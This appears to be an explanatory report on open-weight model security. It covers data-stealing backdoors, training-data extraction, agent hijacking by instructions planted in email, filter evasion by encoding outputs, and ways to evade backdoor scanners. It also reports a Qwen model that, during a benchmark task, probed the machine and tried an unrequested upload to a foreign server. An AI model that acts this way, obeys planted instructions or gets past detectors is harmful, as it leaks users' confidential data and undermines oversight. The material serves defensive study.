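|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | The finished weights | Dozens of individual examples |
| Wen and colleagues | The text in question and the model's probability scores | Whether that text was in the training data |
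| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs from many thousands of requests | Queries, mixed with invented ones |
| Li and colleagues | Outputs from requests, after the adopter has run the malicious code | Passwords and other secrets with a recognisable format |

If an adopter keeps the fine-tuned model on an internal system that only its own staff can use, the collector gets nothing. The data is still in the weights, so this protection lasts only as long as the access controls do. A dishonest employee could run the extraction, and so could a stranger who found the server open to the internet, as thousands of servers are. An internal agent that reads outside emails is a less obvious risk, because a collector could email it the secret instruction, though the agent would also have to send the output back.

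Publishing the fine-tuned weights is the most dangerous choice, because anyone can run the model on their own hardware and generate a million outputs without the adopter knowing. A hospital that publishes its fine-tuned radiology model should assume that someone will try to recover the reports used to train it, whether or not the original model contained a backdoor.

A public chatbot falls in between. If it allowed each account 1,000 requests a day, a single account would need 15 days to make the 15,000 requests behind the 39.6% result, and at least 100 days to make 100,000. A state could open a hundred accounts and finish in a day, but thousands of near-identical requests would look strange in the logs. The adopter could also block any output that copies a long passage from its own training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest such filtering as future work. An attacker could get around a simple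 filter by having the model encode its output, as Li and colleagues did to get 94% of their stolen secrets past a safety filter.

The targets are therefore organizations that fine-tune the model on confidential records and then let the public use it, perhaps a bank with a customer chatbot or a government office with an online helpdesk.

Someone other than the developer could also mount the attack, using a doctored copy of a well-known model. To help adopters recognise such copies, Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. Checksums don't help if the developer did the tampering. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that an attacker may not need to alter the model. Someone who contributes a small part of the fine-tuning data can make the other contributors' questions easier to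 extract, and this worked better than Zhang and colleagues' backdoor. An adopter that collects training examples from the public would face this risk with a model from any country.

The firm in Lyon could avoid most of this by running two models. Its estimators would use one trained on past bids, and its website would use an ordinary one that was not trained on them.

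## Has hidden data collection been found in released models, and could testing find it?

As of 5 December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a major developer, whether Chinese, American or European, building its official weights to collect users' data. Third parties have uploaded malicious files to model hubs, but those files are not evidence of what Alibaba or DeepSeek puts in its own releases.

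This is only limited reassurance, because people haven't searched thoroughly. Most published examinations looked at the code that comes with a model or at how easily outsiders can trick the model. Methods for finding a backdoor in the weights are new, and researchers have tried them mainly on small models.

### The Qwen upload

The closest thing to a case of hidden data collection is the blocked upload that Cohere describes in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. The model was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, it was downloaded more than three million times in the two months after its release.

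Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) describes what happened when Cohere gave the model a task from a Microsoft benchmark for security agents. The model had to write a rule for detecting malware that someone downloads into a temporary folder and then runs. In its written reasoning, it ruled out using any tools, but it then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test machine had no route to the internet. On an ordinary laptop, Cohere wrote, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed."

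This behavior fits a backdoor poorly, although it resembles an attacker probing for a way in. The test string was worthless, and the model wrote a normal detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. By contrast, the poisoned models in SilentCall made the hostile call on more than 99% of requests containing the trigger.

The destination is also odd for spying, because a spy needs stolen data to reach an address the spy controls. Check Point restarted the model from just before the address in its upload command and let it finish the command 64 times. According to Wes, the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. In another experiment, swapping the names of two file-transfer programs in an earlier command changed how often the model went on to use the network.

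Wes points out that these replays begin after the model had started a tool call, so they can't measure how often it would attempt an upload nobody asked for. Cohere puts the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000. Even so, agents making a million calls a day could attempt several such uploads.

Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought a quirk of training was more likely, which seems right. Alibaba probably trains its agents on practice machines in its own cloud, so the model may have repeated a routine it learned there, though nobody has confirmed this. Alibaba had not answered questions from two news outlets by the next day. Cohere had a commercial reason to publicise the incident, since it sells private AI systems and, as AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes, is a rival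 of Alibaba.

Alibaba Cloud has acknowledged a practice closer to deliberate collection, but apparently not through model weights. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company said in December that it would stop using prompts to seek local data and operating instructions from AI agents. It described the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures. An agent running an American model could presumably receive the same prompts, and the danger would depend on whether the agent followed them.

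### What the examinations of DeepSeek R1 covered

Security companies began examining DeepSeek R1 within days of its release in January 2025. In *DeepSh*t*, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) reported that HiddenLayer had found nothing overtly malicious or suspicious in the official repository's code. The weights were in the safer safetensors format. They warned that the code could change at any moment and that the result might not hold for derivative models. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face already returned more than a thousand models. They advised companies not to use R1 in real products until researchers had examined it further.

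Protect AI also scanned the official release and reported no backdoors. Its scanner checks for vulnerabilities and known security issues, so this result probably doesn't cover behaviour trained into the weights.

HiddenLayer later looked at R1's computational graph, a map of the model's operations and their order. Evans (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Architecture*, used the graph to make a fingerprint that matched R1 and its sister model V3 but none of nearly 50,000 other public models. A company can use the fingerprint to check whether staff have installed R1 without permission.

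Gradient Flow cites HiddenLayer's work as finding no evidence of "country-specific backdoors", which makes the examination sound broader than it was. Some backdoors do change the graph, including HiddenLayer's own Agentic ShadowLogic, which intercepts an agent's tool calls. But training a backdoor into a model changes the numbers in its tables without changing the order of the operations, so a poisoned SilentCall model would have the same graph as a clean one.

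### How often agents obey planted instructions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026, according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). CAISI's most relevant tests measure agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. If the Lyon firm's agent reads incoming email, an attacker could send a message instructing it to forward last year's prices.

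CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, were on average twelve times as likely as American ones to obey planted instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

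The twelvefold ratio alone doesn't show how often the agents obeyed. The rates could have been 12% for DeepSeek and 1% for the American models, or 96% and 8%. The American average can't have been much above 8%, because twelve times that is close to 100%.

CAISI got a very different result when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, as none of its attempts to hijack the model succeeded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office where agents used email, a calendar and documents. The testers planted instructions in all three to carry out four different malicious tasks. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, they ran separate trials to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks.

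The testers also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. The 2025 and 2026 figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a company subject to the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek had clearly built a model that was hard to hijack.

A model that follows instructions from strangers is useful to any spy who can send it text. A Russian agency or a rival engineering firm could email the Lyon agent as easily as a Chinese agency could. If China had weakened R1 on purpose, every other country could have exploited the weakness too.

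Carelessness explains the result at least as well as a deliberate weakness does. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Helping criminals write scams brings Chinese intelligence no obvious benefit, so DeepSeek had probably put little effort into this kind of safety training. But a deliberate weakness would produce the same results in CAISI's tests.

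CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so its results apply to the released model, not Z.ai's hosted service. The assessment covers the model's abilities, resistance to hijacking and refusals, but includes no search for a hidden trigger. CAISI's successor will assess foreign systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior," according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

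### Code that gets worse when the customer changes

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a prompt could make R1 write less secure code. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, R1's code had serious flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no such words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* lists typical flaws, such as passwords written directly into the code and careless handling of user input.

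CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. Chinese rules require AI models to follow the official political line, and training a model to treat Tibet or Falun Gong negatively may have made its work on them worse in general. The training data might also contain weaker code for these subjects, perhaps because volunteers wrote more of it. CrowdStrike says similar biases could affect any language model.

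Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports a similar effect in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The model was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for "a US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, about 48% of the American one's would be. When the prompt asked for secure code, the American contractor's apps were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. Luria's company, Hirundo, offers a modified Qwen3-Coder as a fix, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

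Neither model collected data in these tests, and anyone who finds a flaw in the code can exploit it. But R1 had been public for months before CrowdStrike found the pattern. Ordinary benchmarks can miss a change in how an official release behaves under a particular condition, even if nobody intended that change.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

Testing a model by asking it questions reveals a backdoor only if one of the questions contains the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion (50,000³) possible three-token triggers. Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a backdoor leaves even when it hasn't been triggered.

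Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that uses two such traces. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training text. It then tries these fragments as triggers and looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations and its output. The scanner has to run the suspect model, but it doesn't need a clean earlier version. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well when the backdoor has a more general effect, such as making the model write insecure code.

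*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that a scanner of this type found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Khilar's own method, from November 2026, subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It does this without running the suspect model.

Those raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of a model tend to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares them with the scores from a few clean fine-tunes. If token t scores s_t in the suspect model, and its scores in the clean ones have an average of m_t and a standard deviation of d_t, its adjusted score is

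z_t = (s_t − m_t) / d_t

The method flags the token with the highest adjusted score as a suspected part of the trigger. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. With so few tests, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in five.

Khilar then tried to evade the method and succeeded in two ways. First, Khilar trained the backdoor only into layers that the method doesn't read, and filled the layers it does read with changes unrelated to the trigger. The method then found none of the 16 triggers. When the unrelated changes were random noise, all eight backdoors still worked every time. Second, Khilar penalised the model during training whenever the trigger's score rose. This hid the trigger at every penalty strength Khilar tried, without reducing accuracy.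 The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, so a better way of combining the scores might catch it.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a language model to judge the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model. A script compares the original and fine-tuned weights and writes a one-page list of the tokens that the fine-tuning affected most. The language model reads this page and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, then decides whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that matters for security.

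Bulut tested this on a very small Google model, Gemma 3 270M, with backdoors that change where the model's code sends web requests.

| Backdoor | Found from the weights |
|---|---|
| Requests go to an address with a different ending | 40 of 47 |
| Requests go to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| The code sends an extra request to a telemetry address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changes | 0 of 12 |
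| Different ending, with the backdoor in a LoRA add-on | 0 of 48 |

The extra request most resembles spying, because the program would still work while also contacting someone else. The method missed more than half of these backdoors and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models.

That false-alarm rate of about 2% is low for a company checking one model but high for a hub. Suppose a hub checks 100,000 fine-tuned models, and 100 of them contain the backdoor in the first row. The method would find about 85 of those but also flag nearly 2,200 clean models, so fewer than 4% of the flagged models would contain the backdoor.

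A check that needs less computation did better in Bulut's tests. It ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. With this list, the language model found 46 of the 47 main backdoors and 41 of the 48 in LoRA add-ons. Bulut did not test either check against an attacker who knew about it.

Khilar's method, both of Bulut's checks and the weight comparison in the SilentCall study all need a clean earlier version of the model, so they are of little use if the original developer is the suspect. Microsoft's scanner does not need a clean version for comparison.

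Larger models are also harder to test. In earlier research that Khilar cites, one weight-based detector worked perfectly on models with 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Kimi K3 is 400 times the size of those 7-billion-weight models. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures."

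### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners may not catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that a model's builder can sometimes hide a backdoor that no practical test will reveal.

Their simpler construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The builder adds a signature check to the model, so that an input with a valid signature sets off the backdoor and every other input gets the normal answer. Testers without the key could try inputs for centuries without finding one that works. But this hides the backdoor only from people who test the model from outside. Someone with the weights might notice the signature check.

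The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights. It applies to certain simple two-layer networks in which the builder is supposed to fill one layer with random numbers. A dishonest builder instead picks numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, and can use the pattern to control the output. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that the proof assumes is too hard for any realistic computer. Nobody has proved that assumption, and the signature version relies on a similar one.

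The second proof does not cover today's language models, which have many more layers and whose developers train nearly all the weights. According to Khilar, later work has extended such results to some larger networks, including image models. One result holds against a tester with unlimited computing power.

If an attacker installs a backdoor by training on poisoned examples, the model has to be able to learn the trigger from those examples. Khilar cites a researcher, Kaneko, who argues that a tester with the weights could then reconstruct the trigger. SilentCall and the backdoors in Khilar's and Bulut's tests all had learnable triggers. Unlike someone who only poisons the data, a developer can set the weights any way it likes. But nobody seems to have shown how to put a provably undetectable backdoor into a large language model that still works well.

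### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the test was to catch the backdoor. If p is the probability of a backdoor before the test, d is the chance that the test would find it, and the test never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose an adopter estimates a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. A scanner that finds 36 of 41 backdoors has a detection rate, d, of about 0.88, so a clean result would lower the estimate to about 0.12%, or 1 in 800. But if the attacker had adapted the backdoor to that scanner, as Khilar did, d could be close to zero and the estimate would stay at about 1%.

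A state has the time and money to test a backdoored model against every published scanner before releasing it. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against tampering by careless criminals than by the intelligence services that people worry about. Scanning still makes a state's job harder, because a backdoor has to evade future scanners as well as today's.

A lack of alarms may not mean that an auditor has cleared a model. In one experiment that Bulut cites, two language models audited 103 public models that the researchers had not altered. One auditor flagged a single model and gave no verdict on the other 102, so it raised at most one false alarm but cleared none of the models.

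An adopter can get a firmer answer by testing the software around the model. Wes suggests taking a job that an agent should be able to do offline, checking which tools and network addresses the agent can reach, removing any it doesn't need, and confirming that it can still do the job. If the Lyon firm's agent can draft a bid with its internet access blocked, the firm can leave the block in place, whether or not anyone finds a trigger in the model.

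## What do published weights reveal about training data, developers and the people in the data?

Anyone who can search a model's weights for a hidden trigger can also search them for information the developer wants to keep private. Rival companies, lawyers and intelligence agencies can recover some of the training text word for word, make rough estimates about the rest, and see how the developer designed the model, but they learn almost nothing about who uses it.

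### Text that a model can repeat

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store it, and extraction means recovering that passage from the model. Extracting a long, unusual passage is good evidence of memorisation, because the model has no other source for it. But a model may have memorised passages that nobody has found the right prompt to extract.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books 14 models had memorised. They took stretches of 100 tokens from each book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. If y_t is the token at position t, this probability is

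p = p(y_51 | earlier tokens) × p(y_52 | earlier tokens) × … × p(y_100 | earlier tokens)

Because p is the product of fifty probabilities, it would be only about 0.5% (0.9^50) even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%.

Someone who has both the weights and the passage can calculate p in a single pass, without generating any text. Someone who wants the model to write the passage out has to keep trying, and the chance of at least one exact copy in n attempts is

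1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage on each attempt, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of reproducing it at least once, and 3,000 give a 95% chance. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 35.2% chance per attempt, so ten attempts would give a 98.7% chance.

A collector can make thousands of attempts at little cost on their own hardware, but one who doesn't already know the text can't tell which of 1,000 different continuations is real. When the probability of reproducing a text is low, this method is therefore much better for confirming that a model has memorised a known document than for discovering an unknown one.

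The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta and some other developers trained on. Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. When Cooper and colleagues gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and searched for the most likely continuation, it produced a near-perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book. They intervened only to add a new chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter.

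An average would hide a case like this, because the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages picked at random from Books3. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Training choices also seem to have a large effect on how much a model memorises. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from DeepSeek's first large model. All three are similar in size. The two Chinese models are old, so newer Chinese releases may differ.

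To check that the method was not picking up lucky guesses, the researchers ran it on books published after Meta had trained the Llama models. In the example they describe in detail, no passage had a probability above a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. A gap that large makes it implausible that a passage would reach the threshold by chance.

This control also lets outsiders learn things that developers have not disclosed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had not said whether they used Books3, but Cooper and colleagues concluded that all three had very likely trained on at least parts of some of the same books. The test identifies the text but not where the developer got it. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete passages from one because that book quotes the King James Bible and a famous speech by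 Barack Obama.

A longer prompt often recovers more training text. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. An agency that held the first few pages of a leaked report could therefore recover more of the rest than one that held a single sentence, but only if the report was in the training data, and most secret reports aren't.

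### How much text the weights can hold

The weights are far too small to contain everything a model has read. *How much can language models memorize?*, first published in 2025, estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. To measure this, the researchers used data with no general patterns to learn, so the models could get right only what they had stored. They gave the models more and more data until the amount stored stopped rising.

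At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

For comparison, the main training text of OLMo 2, an American model whose developer publishes its data, takes up 22.4 terabytes, about 6,200 times as much. Even if good compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the model could store less than 0.2% of it.

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight comes from models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and it depends on the model and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight in a different set-up, where small models had to memorise random labels. At that rate, an 8-billion-weight model would hold only 0.8 gigabytes.

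Neither figure means that any particular secret is safe. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information, so 28.8 billion bits could hold more than 800 million of them. The risk to a secret depends on which items the model stores, and training favours two kinds.

Models tend to memorise two kinds of text. The first is repeated text. If a licence notice appears on a million web pages, storing it once improves the model's predictions a million times. This probably explains why famous quotations turn up in models from so many developers. The second is text that general knowledge of language doesn't help to predict. A model can predict most of an ordinary sentence from its grammar and subject, but it can only get a password right by storing it. A password that appears once among trillions of words will usually leave too faint a trace to recover, but one that appears on dozens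 of copied pages is much more likely to be recoverable.

A model's limited capacity protects fine-tuning data even less. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this data often takes up less than a gigabyte and that a model can easily memorise it. The Lyon engineering firm's old bids would be much more exposed than a typical web page, even if nobody had tampered with the model to make it leak.

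### The training examples developers keep to themselves

Developers also have small, valuable datasets of their own, made up of selected questions, worked solutions and examples of good answers. They train a model on these after it has learned from trillions of words of general text. This stage, called post-training, accounts for much of the difference between competing models, and few developers publish the data they use for it.

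*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to recover some of a model's post-training data. Chat software wraps each message in special markers that show whether the user or the model is speaking. Developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training. If someone gives the model only the marker that opens a user's message, the model makes up a question and answers it, and the result often closely resembles a post-training example.

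The researchers generated a million such samples from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 examples in one stage of its post-training data. Checking for matching letters found almost no matches. Scoring similarity in meaning found at least ten times as many. The model reproduced one maths problem with the same sum, answer and explanation, but different wrong options. The two versions scored 0.99 for similarity in meaning and only 0.70 for similarity in spelling.

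Whether that counts as a leak depends on what the collector wants. A rival developer can use the altered maths problem for training just as effectively as the original, but a version with different numbers would be useless to an agency that wanted a bank balance or a map reference.

The recovered examples were good enough for rivals to train a model on. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 of them and compared it with one trained on the real data. The first model did about as well or better on six of eight tests, but scored 50% against the other's 66% on following instructions and 17% against 21% on competition maths. The researchers had used Google's Gemini 2.5 to clean up the examples, which may partly explain the first model's performance.

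They also recovered questions from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and training rewards it for correct answers. This was more surprising, because that process does not directly reward the model for remembering the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with 7 billion weights, repeated some of its practice questions word for word.

The trick doesn't work directly on hosted models, because the host adds the markers. But a company that distils another model, by training on its outputs, may unknowingly take in some of the original developer's examples. If the company then publishes its own weights, those examples could leak again.

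### Working backwards from two sets of weights

Many developers publish both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. The difference between the two sets of weights is the combined effect of the fine-tuning data, and researchers have begun to use it to infer information about that data.

Morris and colleagues did this by looking for public text that would have had the same effect on the weights. Training on a text x pushes the weights in a direction g(x). The method picks texts one at a time so that their total push, Σ g(x), is as close as possible to θ_f − θ_0, the direction from the base weights θ_0 to the fine-tuned weights θ_f.

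In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to sort news stories into four categories. They used the method to select 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia extracts, with the fine-tuned model supplying the category labels. A new model trained on 1,000 randomly selected extracts sorted 65% of news stories correctly, compared with 80% for one trained on the extracts selected by the method and 88% for one trained on the real news data. The method did less well on two other tasks, reaching 60% and 64%, compared with 88% and 81% for the real data.

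This recovers some of what the model learned from its training data, but very little of the text itself. The chosen passages came from Wikipedia, and by the researchers' measures they were only slightly more similar to the real training data than random passages were. The results improved when the researchers included some of the real data among the candidates, so an agency that already had stolen documents might be able to tell that some of them were in the training set.

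IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for part of this work through a programme on identifying who wrote anonymous texts. The funding is therefore weak evidence that those services want to reconstruct training data.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the easier problem of estimating how much of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known categories. It creates a series of hypothetical models with weights between those of the base and fine-tuned models. For each one, it measures how strongly sample texts from each category would have pushed the model towards the fine-tuned version. A small network then converts these measurements into estimated shares.

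The average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT, an early Google model, and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing that every category had an equal share, without looking at the model, gave an error of 15.4 points, so the GPT-2 error was only about a third lower.

WARP also needs samples from the same source as the real data, and its best version needs dozens of practice models trained on known mixtures. Both models tested are tiny by today's standards, and Huang and colleagues leave large ones to future work. If a defence contractor published a model fine-tuned on its maintenance manuals, a foreign agency might one day estimate what share of the manuals dealt with sonar. But the agency would need comparable manuals, and it might learn nearly as much by asking the model about sonar. A developer can block both methods by withholding the base model, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models.

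### Was this document in the training data?

An agency may already have a document and want to know whether a foreign developer trained on it. If the document was supposed to be secret, a positive result would suggest that someone had leaked or stolen it.

Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, works poorly on large models unless the developer has prepared the model for it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods on models with up to 1 billion weights. The method involves training many reference models to show how a model behaves when it has seen a text and when it hasn't. In practical settings it scored below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

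A test with a score of 0.7 would produce mostly false alarms in a search through many documents. If its results for seen and unseen documents follow two bell curves of equal width, and its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, it would find about 6% of the seen ones. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 government memos, of which 100 were in the training data. It would find about 6 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

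Cost is another obstacle, because nobody is going to train dozens of reference copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 to check some memos. Weaker methods avoid reference models, but Hayes and colleagues describe those methods' success as close to arbitrary.

Memorised text is much easier to detect. If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing 50 tokens of a memo's unusual wording, that wording was almost certainly in its training data. The agency would still have to rule out that it came from a newspaper quoting the memo. The agency could infer very little from a low probability, since models don't memorise most of their training data.

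### What the smaller files give away

A developer can't publish a working model without revealing its design, which the configuration file describes. The file for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, lists 36 layers, each with 128 blocks called experts. Only 4 of the experts in a layer process any one token, so about 5.1 billion of the model's 117 billion weights are active for each token. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* gives the same figures, so rivals didn't need the file in this case.

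Rivals can combine the design with other disclosures. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active weights and D is the number of training tokens. OpenAI has said that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, and

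D ≈ 3 × 10^24 / (6 × 5.1 billion) ≈ 100 trillion tokens

The estimate doubles if we assume faster 8-bit arithmetic. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but it gives a competitor a much better idea of the scale than OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, which specifies only "trillions of tokens".

The tokeniser gives clues about data sources. Developers build its vocabulary from a large sample of text by repeatedly joining characters that often appear together, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it was common in the sample. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens and extends the one OpenAI uses for closed models such as GPT-4o.

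Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, studied this vocabulary by calculating the overall size of the row of numbers that the model stores for each token. About 936 tokens had very small rows, probably because they never appeared in training. Some of the largest rows belonged to English words and fragments that are common in code and step-by-step reasoning, such as "code", "accordingly" and "Let's". Finke suggests that coding practice may have been the last stage of training.

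Many of the largest rows for non-English tokens belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites. The vocabulary also includes the name of a Chinese website for nationalists and military enthusiasts.

A phrase can enter the vocabulary without appearing in the model's training data, because developers may build the vocabulary from different text. Finke therefore asked several OpenAI models, including the closed GPT-5, to translate about fifty of the strange Chinese tokens, four times each. GPT-5 got 18 of them right every time, including the name of the nationalist website, and failed completely on many others. Anthropic's Claude 4, which splits text differently, translated them all correctly, so the phrases themselves were easy. GPT-5's failures therefore suggest that those tokens appeared rarely or never in its training data.

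So the open weights helped an outsider learn something about a closed model's training data. The models also tended to do better on phrases that appear more often on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Finke treats this only as weak evidence that OpenAI collected text there, since phrases that are common on GitHub may be common everywhere. One reader objected that many things affect the size of a row, and that the argument about unused tokens depends on training details OpenAI hasn't published.

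Similar clues appear in a model's last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each token. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, used a standard mathematical technique to find groups of tokens that this layer tends to favour together. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the most tightly knit group consisted of English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the long "s" that looks like an "f". Miyashita infers that Google trained Gemma on many scanned old books.

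That seems plausible for Google, which has scanned millions of books, but the size of the collection is harder to judge. Tokens that rarely appear in the training data may also end up with similar rows, so a tight group could mean that old spellings were common in the vocabulary sample but rare in the training data.

Comparing versions shows what fine-tuning changed. Miyashita found that this layer was almost identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma, but that Alibaba's chat training had changed it substantially in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Some groups of offensive words appeared in both versions of Qwen, which suggests they came from the original training text and later training hadn't removed them. If Bulut's list of the tokens most affected by fine-tuning were full of words for ship engines, a reader could guess what the adopter wanted the model for.

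Distillation is harder to detect, because no file records whose outputs a developer trained on. A matching tokeniser and design suggest that one model started from another's weights, but a developer can distil one model into another with a completely different design. Outsiders can look for borrowed habits, such as a model naming another company when asked who made it. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model can also pick up these habits from the chatbot-written text that is now common on the web. Thinking Machines disclosed that it had used Kimi K2.5 in training Inkling, which might have been difficult to prove without the disclosure.

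### People in the training data

Text that people type into a chatbot can enter a model's weights only if the developer later trains on it. Running DeepSeek's weights on your own computer doesn't change them. But DeepSeek may train on what people type into its app, so a secret typed there could in principle end up in a later public release, where any government could look for it.

The chance is small for any single conversation. The developer would have to select it, fail to filter out the personal details, and train on it often enough for the model to memorize them. Repetition raises the chance, so a model is more likely to memorize a confidential template that everyone in an office pastes into the app every day than something one person mentions once.

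Most personal data in the weights probably comes from the web. In 2023, *The Washington Post* found copies of voter registration records from Colorado and Florida in C4, the collection of web pages on which Hayes and colleagues trained their models.

Some of this data can be extracted from a model. In a 2021 study cited by Cooper and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that they suspected of containing memorised training text, and confirmed that 604 did. Of these, 46 included the names of people outside news stories and 32 included contact details, some of them for private individuals. One output gave a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and postal address.

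GPT-2 was small and trained on far less text than current models. Larger models generally memorise more, but developers have become better at removing duplicates and personal details from training data, so the old rate is a poor guide to a model released today. Hosted models can leak training text too. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to print some, including someone's email signature, by asking it to repeat a word for ever.

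Having the weights helps an agency that wants information about one person, such as an engineer's phone number. Any model will produce a plausible number if the prompt demands one, and most such numbers will be wrong. With the weights, the agency can calculate the probability the model assigns to each number. A model with no information about the number would give each ten-digit possibility a chance of about one in 10 billion. If it gives one number a 1% chance, that number probably appeared in the training data, perhaps next to the engineer's name.

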